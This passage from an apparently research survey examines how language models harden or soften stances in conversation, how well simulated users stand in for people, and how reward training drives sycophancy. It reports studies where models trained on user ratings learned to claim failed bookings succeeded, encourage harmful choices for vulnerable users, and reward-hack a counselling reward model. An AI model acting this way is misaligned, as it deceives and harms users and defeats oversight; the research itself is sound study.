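An attractor can produce both hardening and softening. Suppose a model's usual level on some topic is +1.2 and it closes half the remaining gap each round. If it starts at +0.4, it moves to +0.8, +1.0 and +1.1, which looks like entrenchment. If it starts at +2.0, it moves to +1.6, +1.4 and +1.3, which looks like giving way. Only the starting stance, which the experimenter assigned, differs between the two cases. Hardening is better evidence of self-reinforcement if the model moves past its usual level or started there.

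When a model already supports a statement, its tendency to agree can also look like hardening. For Llama-3.1-8B, this tendency was about as strong as the pull of the usual view. Brockers and colleagues could detect it because they also tested each statement in negated form.

They then tried to make assigned stances persist by changing the model's weights. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of opinion and trained a separate version of Mixtral, an older open-weight model, on 725 messages from each level. The attractors of these versions lined up with the opinions in their training messages. The version trained on strong disagreement returned to a level on the "disagree" side, which no model without this training did, even when the prompt told it to disagree strongly. The trained versions still responded to their partners, whose influence seemed to grow slightly.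 The test covered only one model and one topic.

Ko and Geiping used copies without assigned sides as a baseline, and these also settled. The conversations had 20 turns, with a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5 after each one. When the models had assigned sides and talked to a different model, the outcome varied. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models mostly drifted towards neutral from either side, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up supporting it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

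The steady levels are weaker evidence against entrenchment than they look, because Ko and Geiping summarise each model's stance across all topics on a single scale from "oppose" to "support". A model that hardened towards "oppose" on some topics and towards "support" on others could still show a steady level, as model A does in the four-question example.

How far a model moves also depends on its partner. Ko and Geiping converted each model's final message into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Let s_A and s_B be the final messages of models A and B after talking to copies of themselves, and m_A the final message of A after talking to B. The pull of B on A is

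α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The measure is 0 if A ends where it normally does and 1 if it ends at B's usual endpoint. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku, the most resistant model, and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily moved. But in the published pairs, GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, which is from the same company. The measure also covers wording as much as opinion, since Grok's messages became more like its partners' while its stance stayed different from theirs.

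### Messages that push a stance outwards

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found hardening after a single message. In their test, a model played a social media user with an assigned opinion about remote work and an assigned degree of stubbornness. With no memory of earlier messages, it read one post by another model playing a user, then chose its new opinion from 11 levels between −1 and +1.

When the post came from the same side but was milder than the recipient's own opinion, the recipient moved away from the sender and became more extreme in 18 per cent of cases for DeepSeek, 23 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 22 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. After a post from the opposite side, the recipient moved further towards its own side in 27, 40 and 31 per cent of cases respectively.

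These rates may understate the tendency to harden. A recipient at −1 or +1 can't become more extreme, and recipients start there in about four in ten of the possible combinations with a milder post from the same side. If the percentages include those cases, the rate among recipients with room to harden was about 30 to 38 per cent.

But some of the movement is probably noise. The models chose their new opinions partly at random, and there was no control group of recipients that read an unrelated post or no post. Some recipients were also described as rarely changing their minds, which a model may act out by hardening its position. Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire in models that weren't playing a stubborn user.

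The raw mean shift hides these outward moves. It was only −0.029 for DeepSeek, +0.022 for GPT-4.1-mini and about zero for GPT-4o-mini.

The tone of the post mattered too. The experimenters had a user with an opinion of +0.6 write to others with opinions from −0.2 to −0.6. After a neutral post, 53 per cent of the recipients moved towards the sender, compared with 27 per cent when the post included a dismissive remark about people who disagreed.

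Small shifts away from neutral can add up. In the full simulation, 100 users posted to their contacts for 200 steps, and moderate opinions became rarer. By the end, the average distance from neutral was 0.80, and it was about 0.1 higher when a recommendation algorithm added more contacts or readers. The users started in clusters with similar opinions, so they mostly heard from others on their own side. Their hardening is compatible with models giving way to opponents, because a user that follows an ally with a stronger opinion also becomes more extreme.

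### Movement without any discussion

None of these results show how much a stance would have moved if nobody had said anything. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues included a control for this and also tested the most recent models. They gave ten copies of a model short descriptions of people with views on electric car subsidies, such as a climate scientist or the head of a taxpayers' union. In each of 20 rounds, every copy read the others' statements, wrote its own and filled in a questionnaire. Three of the six items favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so a copy that agreed with everything would score 0 on a scale from −1 to +1.

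In the control, the copies filled in the same questionnaire 20 times with their own recent answers in the context, but neither read nor wrote statements. The table covers the version with five strong supporters and five strong opponents. The spread is the standard deviation of the ten stances. If the two camps are equally far from the midpoint, the spread roughly equals that distance.

| Model | Spread, no discussion | Spread, discussion | Absolute shift, no discussion | Absolute shift, discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
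|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

Every copy of every model stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but 40 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 copies left theirs when there was discussion. Half of those crossed the midpoint, and the others presumably ended exactly on it. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave way considerably. Both models are newer than GPT-4.1, so newer models don't necessarily hold a position better.

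The control suggests that GPT-4.1's positions can harden without a discussion. In the discussion, its supporters moved from +0.67 to +0.91, but the two camps ended up even further apart without one. If both camps started about 0.67 from the midpoint and moved outwards by the average shift of 0.19, they would end 0.86 from it, which almost matches the measured spread of 0.85. So nearly all the movement without discussion was probably hardening, on both sides.

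Only one side seems to have hardened with discussion. Supporters ended at +0.91 and the spread was 0.75, so opponents can't have ended further out than about −0.59 on average. If they also started around 0.67 from the midpoint, they softened slightly. Discussion reduced GPT-4.1's hardening overall, and the hardening came from answering the same questions repeatedly. This fits the effect of visible earlier answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, although the other models in the same control didn't harden like this.

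A second version used less committed characters, with opinions spread more evenly across the scale and an initial spread of 0.47. Without discussion, the spread grew to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and shrank to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. With discussion, it ended at 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.16 for Claude Opus 5. The Claude Opus 5 copies converged about as much without discussion as with it, which is what an attractor would produce. Without the control, their convergence would have looked like an effect of discussion.

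The control removes both the other participants' arguments and the task of writing statements, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. A better control would have each copy write a statement every round without showing it to the others. The results also come from only three to five runs per condition. However, when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the discussions with the less committed characters on a different topic, a four-day working week, the models ranked in nearly the same order.

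They also tried to widen the gap between the camps. When the copies could choose whose statements to read, GPT-4.1 copies chose others with similar views, and their final spread rose from 0.34 to 0.44. When the copies belonged to labelled groups, GPT-4.1's spread grew from its initial 0.47 to 0.58, while the other models' spread stayed the same or shrank. When all the copies started neutral, they never split into camps. In these experiments, discussion could preserve or widen an existing division but didn't create one.

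### Does a longer conversation change more?

Models' stated views change mostly in the early rounds. In Brockers and colleagues' discussions, stances changed little after the first round or two. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet after different numbers of rounds and found that stated choices changed early and then levelled off, while the models' actions, such as which tool they chose, kept changing as the persuasion went on. An experiment that measures only ratings may therefore stop while the models' actions are still changing.

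GPT-4o also changed its stance less often as its conversations with people continued. The chance that its next message showed a change fell by about 1.1 percentage points per turn, compared with 1.6 points for people. The study required only five messages, so probably only a few talkative participants went past 20 turns, and the figures for those later turns depend on them.

Conversation length probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. Outward moves appear after one message and softening within a few rounds, while Ko and Geiping's models stayed roughly level for 20 turns. The results depend more on whether the partner opposes the model and whether the stance is the model's own.

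In the final table, "own" means the experimenters measured the stance before the exchange, and "assigned" means a prompt supplied it. In the bus conversation, a person argues against a stance the model chose for itself, which none of the experiments tested. The closest evidence comes from using another model in place of the user, and it shows models softening their positions.

| Stance | Partner | Length | Measure | Direction |
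|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Model that argues against it (Geng and colleagues) | 10 rounds | Agreement from 0 to 100 | Softens in all four models |
| Own | None, one-sided reading (Geng and colleagues) | Up to 80,000 words | Changed answers | 7 to 27% change; can't show hardening |
| Own | Copy of the model, no sides (Ko and Geiping) | 20 turns | Questionnaire from 1 to 5 | Settles; hardening on single topics could cancel out |
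| Assigned | Person who disagrees (*Beyond One-Way Influence*) | At least 5 messages | Five-point rating | Softens; almost no room to harden |
| Assigned | Scripted user who objects without reasons (Hong and colleagues) | 5 turns | Turn and number of flips | Large models hold, small ones flip; can't show hardening |
| Assigned | Different model on the other side (Ko and Geiping) | 20 turns | Questionnaire from 1 to 5 | Softens, reverses or persists, depending on the model |
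| Assigned | Copy with its own assigned opinion (Brockers and colleagues) | 5 rounds | Answer probabilities | Moves to the model's usual level |
| Assigned | Milder post from the same side (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues) | 1 message | 11 levels | Hardens in 18 to 23% of cases |
| Assigned | Post from the opposite side (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues) | 1 message | 11 levels | Hardens in 27 to 40% of cases |
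| Assigned | Nine copies in two camps (Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues) | 20 rounds | Six-item questionnaire | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol soften; GPT-4.1's supporters harden |
| Assigned | None, repeated questions (Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues) | 20 rounds | Six-item questionnaire | GPT-4.1 hardens; Claude Opus 5 softens |

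## How well does a simulated human stand in for a real one?

Most of the conversations described so far had a language model on both sides, partly to save money, although conversations with real people aren't always expensive. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paid 530 people £12 an hour to talk to four models and compare them. Each person spent about 52 minutes, so the 8,473 short conversations cost roughly £5,500, not counting recruitment and running costs.

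Reinforcement learning is harder with people because the model changes at every training step, and each step requires new conversations with the latest version. One small training run in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) used 128 conversations per step for 40 steps, or 5,120 in total. With real users, each step would have to wait for people to finish all 128.

Simulation also lets an experimenter rerun a conversation with only the user's side changed, whereas a person would remember the first run.

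### How a faulty simulator changes the result

Suppose a model starts with a score of 60 in favour of free buses and moves two points towards the user's side after every message. A user who objects six times brings it down to 48. A simulated user who objects twice, is won over and then argues for free buses in the other four messages brings it down to 56 and then up to 64. The experimenter records hardening, although the model only followed the user. A simulated user who concedes too fast can also hide hardening, if the model hardens only when someone keeps resisting it.

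Models that play users tend to agree too readily. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. On a scale from 1 to 10, the users' messages averaged 1.18 for sycophancy when people wrote them and 3.41 when GPT-4o did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar difference in customer service, where real customers complained and simulated ones politely tried another approach.

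The models under test also scored 1.25 points higher for opinionatedness when replying to simulated users than to people, so simulation alone may make a model look firmer. Topic choice may explain part of this. GPT-4o tended to bring up familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion and immigration.

With simulated users, even the link between the user's sycophancy and the model's reversed. When a real person's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be 0.15 points more sycophantic, while with a simulated user it tended to be 0.08 points less sycophantic. These are correlations, but they suggest that a simulation could miss the kind of mutual reinforcement that Mehta and colleagues looked for in real chat logs.

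A simulated user may also drift from its persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the instructions made up a shrinking share of the context. The later rounds of a 20-round experiment might therefore no longer test how a model responds to disagreement. Ko and Geiping mention another study in which instructions to debate made personas less stable, which is a particular problem for experiments on entrenchment.

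If the same model plays both the assistant and the user, a simulated user told to oppose free buses could drift back to the view that both copies normally express. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) found no favouritism between copies of a model in a different task, in which simulated users accepted or rejected an assistant's offers of help. Claude's offers had the highest acceptance rate whichever model played the user, and the Claude user accepted fewer of them (49.5 per cent) than the GPT-5-mini and Qwen users did (about 80 per cent). But accepting help is a weak test of whether two copies share opinions.

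### Comparing beliefs turn by turn

To test whether a simulated user changes its mind as people do, researchers need to know how people's beliefs change *during* a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore and colleagues describe PersuasionTrace, a system they built to record this. People rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, usually for four turns, and people rated the statement again after each of its messages and at the end.

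In an analysis of 84 conversations, 44 people moved by an average of about 4 points and the other 40 by about 44 points. Those who moved a lot did so early and then drifted part of the way back. The division looks sharp partly because the method sorts people into groups even if they vary smoothly. Still, a simulator that always gives way, or one that never moves, misrepresents many of these people.

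The team compared three simulated listeners. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second was also given a description of how the relevant beliefs connect. The third used a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs in which the probability of each depends on others.

The network separates what the simulated person believes from what they say. After each message from the persuader, it goes through three steps:

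1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. For each one, it estimates which beliefs the claim bears on, in which direction, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The network raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on the claim's relevance and on how strongly this simulated person responds to that kind of appeal.
3. A language model writes the person's reply from the updated beliefs.

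Links between beliefs can limit persuasion. Suppose someone gives "social media are making people stupid" a probability of 0.7 if short videos reduce attention spans, and 0.3 if they don't. If their belief that short videos reduce attention spans rises from 0.5 to 0.7, their belief about social media rises from 0.50 to only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Even if they became certain that short videos reduce attention spans, their belief about social media would rise only to 0.7.

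| Listener | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Extra movement from bare repetition | Gap between "for" and "against" | Error in predicting individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 64.7 | +0.076 | 0.154 | 0.1454 |
| Prompt with belief structure | 64.2 | +0.098 | 0.236 | 0.1450 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −0.069 | 0.077 | 0.1429 |
| People | 80.0 | no data | no data | 0.1507 |

In the repetition test, a "naive" persuader just repeated that the proposition was true or false. Both prompted listeners moved more after this than after GPT-5's arguments. In one dialogue about internet censorship, the listener with the ordinary prompt moved by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 after repetition, but by less than 0.01 after arguments. No people faced the naive persuader, so it is an assumption that they would mostly ignore it.

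The next column shows how much easier it was to move a listener in one direction than the other. For the statement that felons should regain the right to vote, the listener with the belief structure in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued for it, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against it. In an entrenchment test, a simulated opponent like this would quickly come to agree with a model that supports voting rights, but would keep arguing with one that opposes them. This bias in the simulator could make the model appear to harden on only one side.

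The choice of listener also changed which persuader looked best. The naive persuader ranked first or second out of six with the prompted listeners, ahead of most of the leading models, but last with the Bayesian network as the listener.

The evidence that the network resembles people is weaker. A language model gave the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind. The last column shows a more direct test, in which Moore and colleagues compared simulated outcomes with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. The three listeners were almost equally accurate, and all predicted slightly better than another person's outcome did. This test covered one statement and 76 people, and the team treats it as a pilot. Using the network widely would also take a lot of work, because each new topic needs its own set of linked beliefs.

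### Groups of models agree too much

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real discussions on a larger scale. The researchers put 2,832 Americans into 708 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics. Participants privately rated the topic on a six-point scale, talked to each of the other three in turn, and rated it again. Before each conversation, they wrote a short public post about their view.

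The team then had language models replay the discussions. Each model played one participant and received that person's demographic details, initial rating, reasons and first post. To measure convergence, the team calculated the change in spread within each group:

ΔSD = SD of final opinions − SD of initial opinions

A negative value means the group moved closer together. The averages for people were close to zero in both their public posts and their private ratings, while the averages for the models were clearly negative.

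The analysis of convergence used seven topics with a known scientific answer, such as whether the positions of the planets at your birth influence your personality. Models may have converged partly because they know the answer, and they might converge less on questions of value. But the result fits what Brockers and colleagues measured, which was a drift towards a model's usual view.

Errors also grew when the simulation wrote the whole conversation. When GPT-5-mini wrote only the next message in a real discussion, its stance differed from the person's by an average of 1.04 points on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The difference rose to 1.28 when models wrote every message after the first post. All the models tested showed the same pattern, so a simulator that looks realistic for one message may be less realistic after ten.

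Fine-tuning made the simulations more accurate. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B either to reproduce messages people had written or, with direct preference optimisation, to favour those messages over its own. On new topics, the average error in full simulations fell from 1.68 to 1.47 with reproduction training and to 1.36 with preference training. With new groups on familiar topics, only preference training helped, reducing the error from 1.65 to 1.36. Both methods also brought convergence much closer to the human level, even though they trained the model only on single messages, not whole discussions.

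### Training a simulator to stay in character

Developers can reward a simulator for keeping to its persona rather than for imitating real messages. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a chat partner, a student and a patient in therapy. Without such training, simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" within a few turns, and a model trained with the simulator can learn to exploit this weakness.

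They measured consistency in three ways. A judge model returns J = 1 if two texts are consistent and J = 0 if they conflict. For a persona P and a simulator's messages r₁ to r_T:

prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min over i < t of J(r_i, r_t), for t from 2 to T

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of messages that fit the persona. Line-to-line consistency is the share of later messages that don't contradict any earlier one. For Q&A consistency, a model answers questions about the simulated person, once from the persona and again from the conversation up to each turn. The score is the share of answers that match.

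A simulated user who should oppose free buses but calls them worth the cost fails the prompt-to-line test. One who claims never to take the bus and later complains about a daily bus ride fails the line-to-line test. A user who switches to the model's side and then defends it can score low on the first test but high on the second, because the user may not contradict most of the earlier lines. Before training, line-to-line scores were usually higher than prompt-to-line scores.

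Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The score rose by 58.5 per cent for the chat partner, 20.6 per cent for the student and 37.6 per cent for the patient. In the abstract, they describe this as cutting inconsistency by over 55 per cent, but that figure seems to be the chat partner's rise in consistency, which is a different measure. If the starting scores were the 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 they report for this model elsewhere in the paper, inconsistency fell by about 95, 96 and 72 per cent. A judge model supplied both the reward and the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences, although a small human evaluation supported the result.

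A simulator trained this way should offer steadier opposition, but Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also penalise it for changing its mind with good reason. A simulated user that never changes its mind is useful for testing whether a model gives way under pressure, but less useful for showing how models behave with ordinary people, some of whom are open to persuasion.

### Do models find the same arguments convincing?

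A realistic simulator should change its mind in response to the same arguments that people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with replies from r/ChangeMyView, where posters mark replies that changed their view. The study used 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

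The models agreed little with the real posters, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. GPT-5.5, the best model, was right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, since half the replies were successful. Another person might not predict a stranger's reaction much better, so this figure alone doesn't show that models respond differently from people.

The test was designed so that the real posters had accepted 50 per cent of the replies. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted too few, about 32 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite too many, about 80 per cent. When Gemini was told to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, its rate fell to about 20 per cent. The same model can therefore simulate a user who is very easy or very hard to persuade, depending on how the prompt describes its role.

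People were more likely to accept replies that introduced new content, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so another company's simulator may have the same bias.

### Checking the simulator

An experimenter can detect some of these faults by measuring the simulated user's stance, as well as the model's, after every turn. If the user was supposed to oppose free buses but ended up supporting them, the conversation no longer tests how the model responds to opposition. Dropping such conversations would bias the sample towards those where the model argued badly, so it is better to report them separately.

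Testing with several simulators shows whether a result depends on one of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks, found large gaps, and narrowed them somewhat by combining simulators with complementary behaviour. For studying entrenchment, it would be useful to pair a simulator that yields with one that is stubborn. Tests after training should include at least one simulator the model hasn't encountered. In *Not Every User Says It All*, models did 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points better with the simulator they had trained with, although differences that large could be noise.

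Samanta and colleagues compared their simulated users with a fixed script, which could not adapt and had neutral acknowledgements between the facts. In medical cases where the simulated patient described symptoms accurately, the probability of the correct urgency level was 0.05 to 0.17 lower in the live conversation than with the script for five of seven models. But the live conversation also contained the model's own replies, so the simulator was not the only difference between the two versions.

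A third version would separate these effects. The experimenter records the user's messages from a live conversation and sends them in the same order to a fresh copy of the model, which writes its own replies. Comparing this version with the live one shows the effect of a user who adapts, and comparing it with the fully scripted one shows the effect of the model's own replies. The recorded objections should make sense on their own so that they also fit the new replies.

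None of these checks shows whether people would produce the same result. In Kirk and colleagues' study, simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall, but they picked the individual participant's favourite only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries and found that the simulation worked worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

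A study should include some real users, which *Beyond One-Way Influence* shows is feasible with its 266 participants. Researchers can also use the real conversations to correct the simulated results. Suppose 2,000 simulated conversations give a directed mean shift of +0.10. On 100 randomly chosen questions that real users also discussed, the shift is +0.02 with people and +0.12 with simulated users. The simulation overstates hardening by 0.10 on these questions, so the corrected estimate is zero. If the difference between real and simulated shifts has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the correction has a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. Adding more simulated conversations would not reduce this error, so a true shift smaller than about 0.06 would be hard to tell from zero.

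## What does each kind of reward push a model towards?

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward replies more common, so how a model's stance shifts during a conversation depends partly on which replies are rewarded. Most rewards don't account for these shifts, but training can still cause them if the people who rate responses prefer agreement or firm answers. Developers who want to prevent this can penalise the shifts or reward the model for being right.

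### Rewards based on people's preferences

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

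As before, training maximises the reward r minus β times the model's departure from its starting version. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of each response is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20 per cent of its responses, and every agreeing response earns one point more reward than every correcting one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. A model that started at 1 per cent would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time with β = 1, so the same reward does little harm to a model that almost never agrees with false claims. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.)

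*Reward tilt* is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus the average reward of the correcting ones. When training is weak, agreement becomes more common if the tilt is positive and less common if it is negative. When training is strong, the highest-scoring responses matter more. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 10% score 5. The tilt is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so agreement rises slightly under weak training (β = 5). Under strong training (β = 1), agreement falls sharply because the few corrections that score 5 outweigh the many that score 0.

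The tilt comes from the people who compare the responses. If they prefer agreement whatever the user's view, a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that covers both sides of every issue. It would reward a model for supporting free buses when the user supports them and for opposing them when the user opposes them. A model that starts in favour of free buses would harden its position with supporters and soften it with opponents. If it talked to equal numbers of each, its directed mean shift could be zero even though its stance moved in every conversation.

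People can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive tilt. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons. But the usual reward model works with log-odds, and the average log-odds of agreement winning are about −0.09, so the tilt favours correction.

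To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or an "Are you sure?" after the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and scored them with three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The reward favoured correction for most prompts, but agreement for about 30 to 40 per cent.

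They then used the tilt to predict behaviour. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement with the user's error rose on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the others. The definition of tilt nearly implies this result, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how much sycophancy RLHF causes. They also compared an existing model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This comparison is closer to real practice but covers only one pair of models.

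The measured tilt may partly reflect style. The instructions for the agreeing responses ruled out acknowledging that the user could be wrong, which probably made those responses sound more certain, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for this. If reward models favour certainty, that also matters for entrenchment, because training would push a model towards firmer answers whatever the user believed.

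Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing response. In the example where agreement earns one extra point, λ = 1 cancels the advantage, and the model goes back to agreeing 20 per cent of the time. They proved that, with a suitable λ, the correction prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and they warn that a model could exploit the detector's errors.

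### Rewards from users

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. This is normally the case when a company trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated such training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). In each round, they collected the latest model's conversations with simulated users, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated.

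One study used four settings in which good ratings and good behaviour were expected to conflict. In one, users asked political questions that revealed their own views, and the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view. In another, a therapy conversation, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when the user wanted encouragement. In a third, a booking tool sometimes failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it.

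In the fourth setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip their medication. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to encourage the harmful choice and leave out the risks. This goes beyond sycophancy, because the users had no firm view to agree with and the model was changing their decisions. A similar reward could teach a model to argue one side more and more firmly if persuaded users give better ratings, though Williams and colleagues didn't test this.

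This can happen even when few users are vulnerable. In one version of the therapy setting, 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, and the model could see notes about each user's character. It learned to give harmful advice to that 2 per cent and behaved normally with the rest. The average change in stance across all users could hide this targeting.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests of sycophancy often showed no change in the trained models.

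The simulated users gave the ratings their prompts called for, so these experiments show what a model learns from such ratings, but not how often real people give them. They also provide little evidence about long conversations, because the main experiments optimised over one or two turns, and training over up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm noticeably.

### Penalties that developers add during training

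More recent work on training models over several turns also found that reward can rise while quality falls. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a counsellor, using a reward model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. They checked quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations.

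With single-reply training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, although the reward kept rising. The model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly, such as starting replies with "Okay", which it did about 60 per cent of the time, and often asking several questions in one reply. In a separate creative writing test, nearly all of the trained model's stories contained the word "galactic".

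The proposed remedy is a list of penalties that grows during training. Every five steps, another language model, GLM 5.2, reads a sample of replies, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one to the list. A judge model then checks every reply against the list. The reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

A habit leaves the list when it no longer appears in the checked replies. With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, while the reward model's score was slightly lower than without them. GLM 5.2 also judged the benchmark, which may have favoured the runs with penalties. But scores from a second judge, Kimi K3, also fell in the run without penalties, from 3.85 to 3.54.

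In the multi-turn version, the model wrote up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of those replies. Baldo and colleagues thought the reward model might penalise repetition if it could see the same opening or question several times in a row. But the MindEval score still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the penalties, the MindEval score stayed high.

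Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to its training data in which the better response showed none of the known bad habits. The new reward model led to the same decline in quality, mostly through different habits. Removing a reward model's preference for firm answers might therefore leave other features for training to exploit.

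None of these experiments measured stances. A developer could penalise a model for sounding surer than in its previous reply when the user has offered no new evidence, but the judge would have to compare replies across the conversation and recognise when new evidence justified the change.

### What a penalty on drift favours

The effect of a direct penalty on drift depends on its mathematical form. The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of any particular training run. Let x be the directed shift on a question, so that positive values mean hardening, and suppose the existing reward is

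ax − kx²/2

Here a is the reward per unit for a small shift towards the initial side, and k sets how quickly the penalty grows for larger shifts. The reward is highest where its slope, a − kx, is zero, so the model settles at x = a/k. With a = 0.2 and k = 1, it hardens by 0.2, like model A in the four-question example.

A *linear penalty* subtracts cx from the reward, which moves the best shift to (a − c)/k. With c = 0.2, the model stops moving. With c = 0.4, it settles at a shift of −0.2, retreating from its position as far as it used to harden. This is a *reversal*, because the directed mean shift changes sign while the absolute shift stays the same. It happens because subtracting cx increases the reward when x is negative.

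Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty is also linear, but overshooting does less harm in their setting. The user there is wrong, so agreeing even less often than at the start is an improvement. By contrast, a directed shift below zero may just mean that the model abandons its position without a good reason.

A *squared penalty*, cx²/2, moves the best shift to a/(k + c), which shrinks as c grows but never changes sign. But a strong penalty also suppresses good updates. With c = 9, a model that would have retreated by 0.5 because of strong evidence retreats by only 0.05.

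An *absolute penalty* subtracts c times the size of x, so the model doesn't move unless the size of a is greater than c. This favours *freezing*, where the model keeps its stance even when the user presents good evidence. A *one-sided penalty* subtracts cx only when x is positive, so it discourages hardening without rewarding retreat.

The table assumes that c = 0.4, k = 1 and the existing reward favours following evidence. Good evidence therefore makes *a* larger in one direction or the other.

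| Penalty | No evidence (a = 0.2) | Good evidence for the model's side (a = 0.5) | Good evidence against it (a = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Linear | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Squared | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| Absolute | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| One-sided | 0 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

No penalty in the table removes the unjustified hardening without also changing at least one of the justified updates, because none takes the evidence into account. The one-sided penalty comes closest, but it makes the model respond much less to evidence for its own side than to evidence against it.

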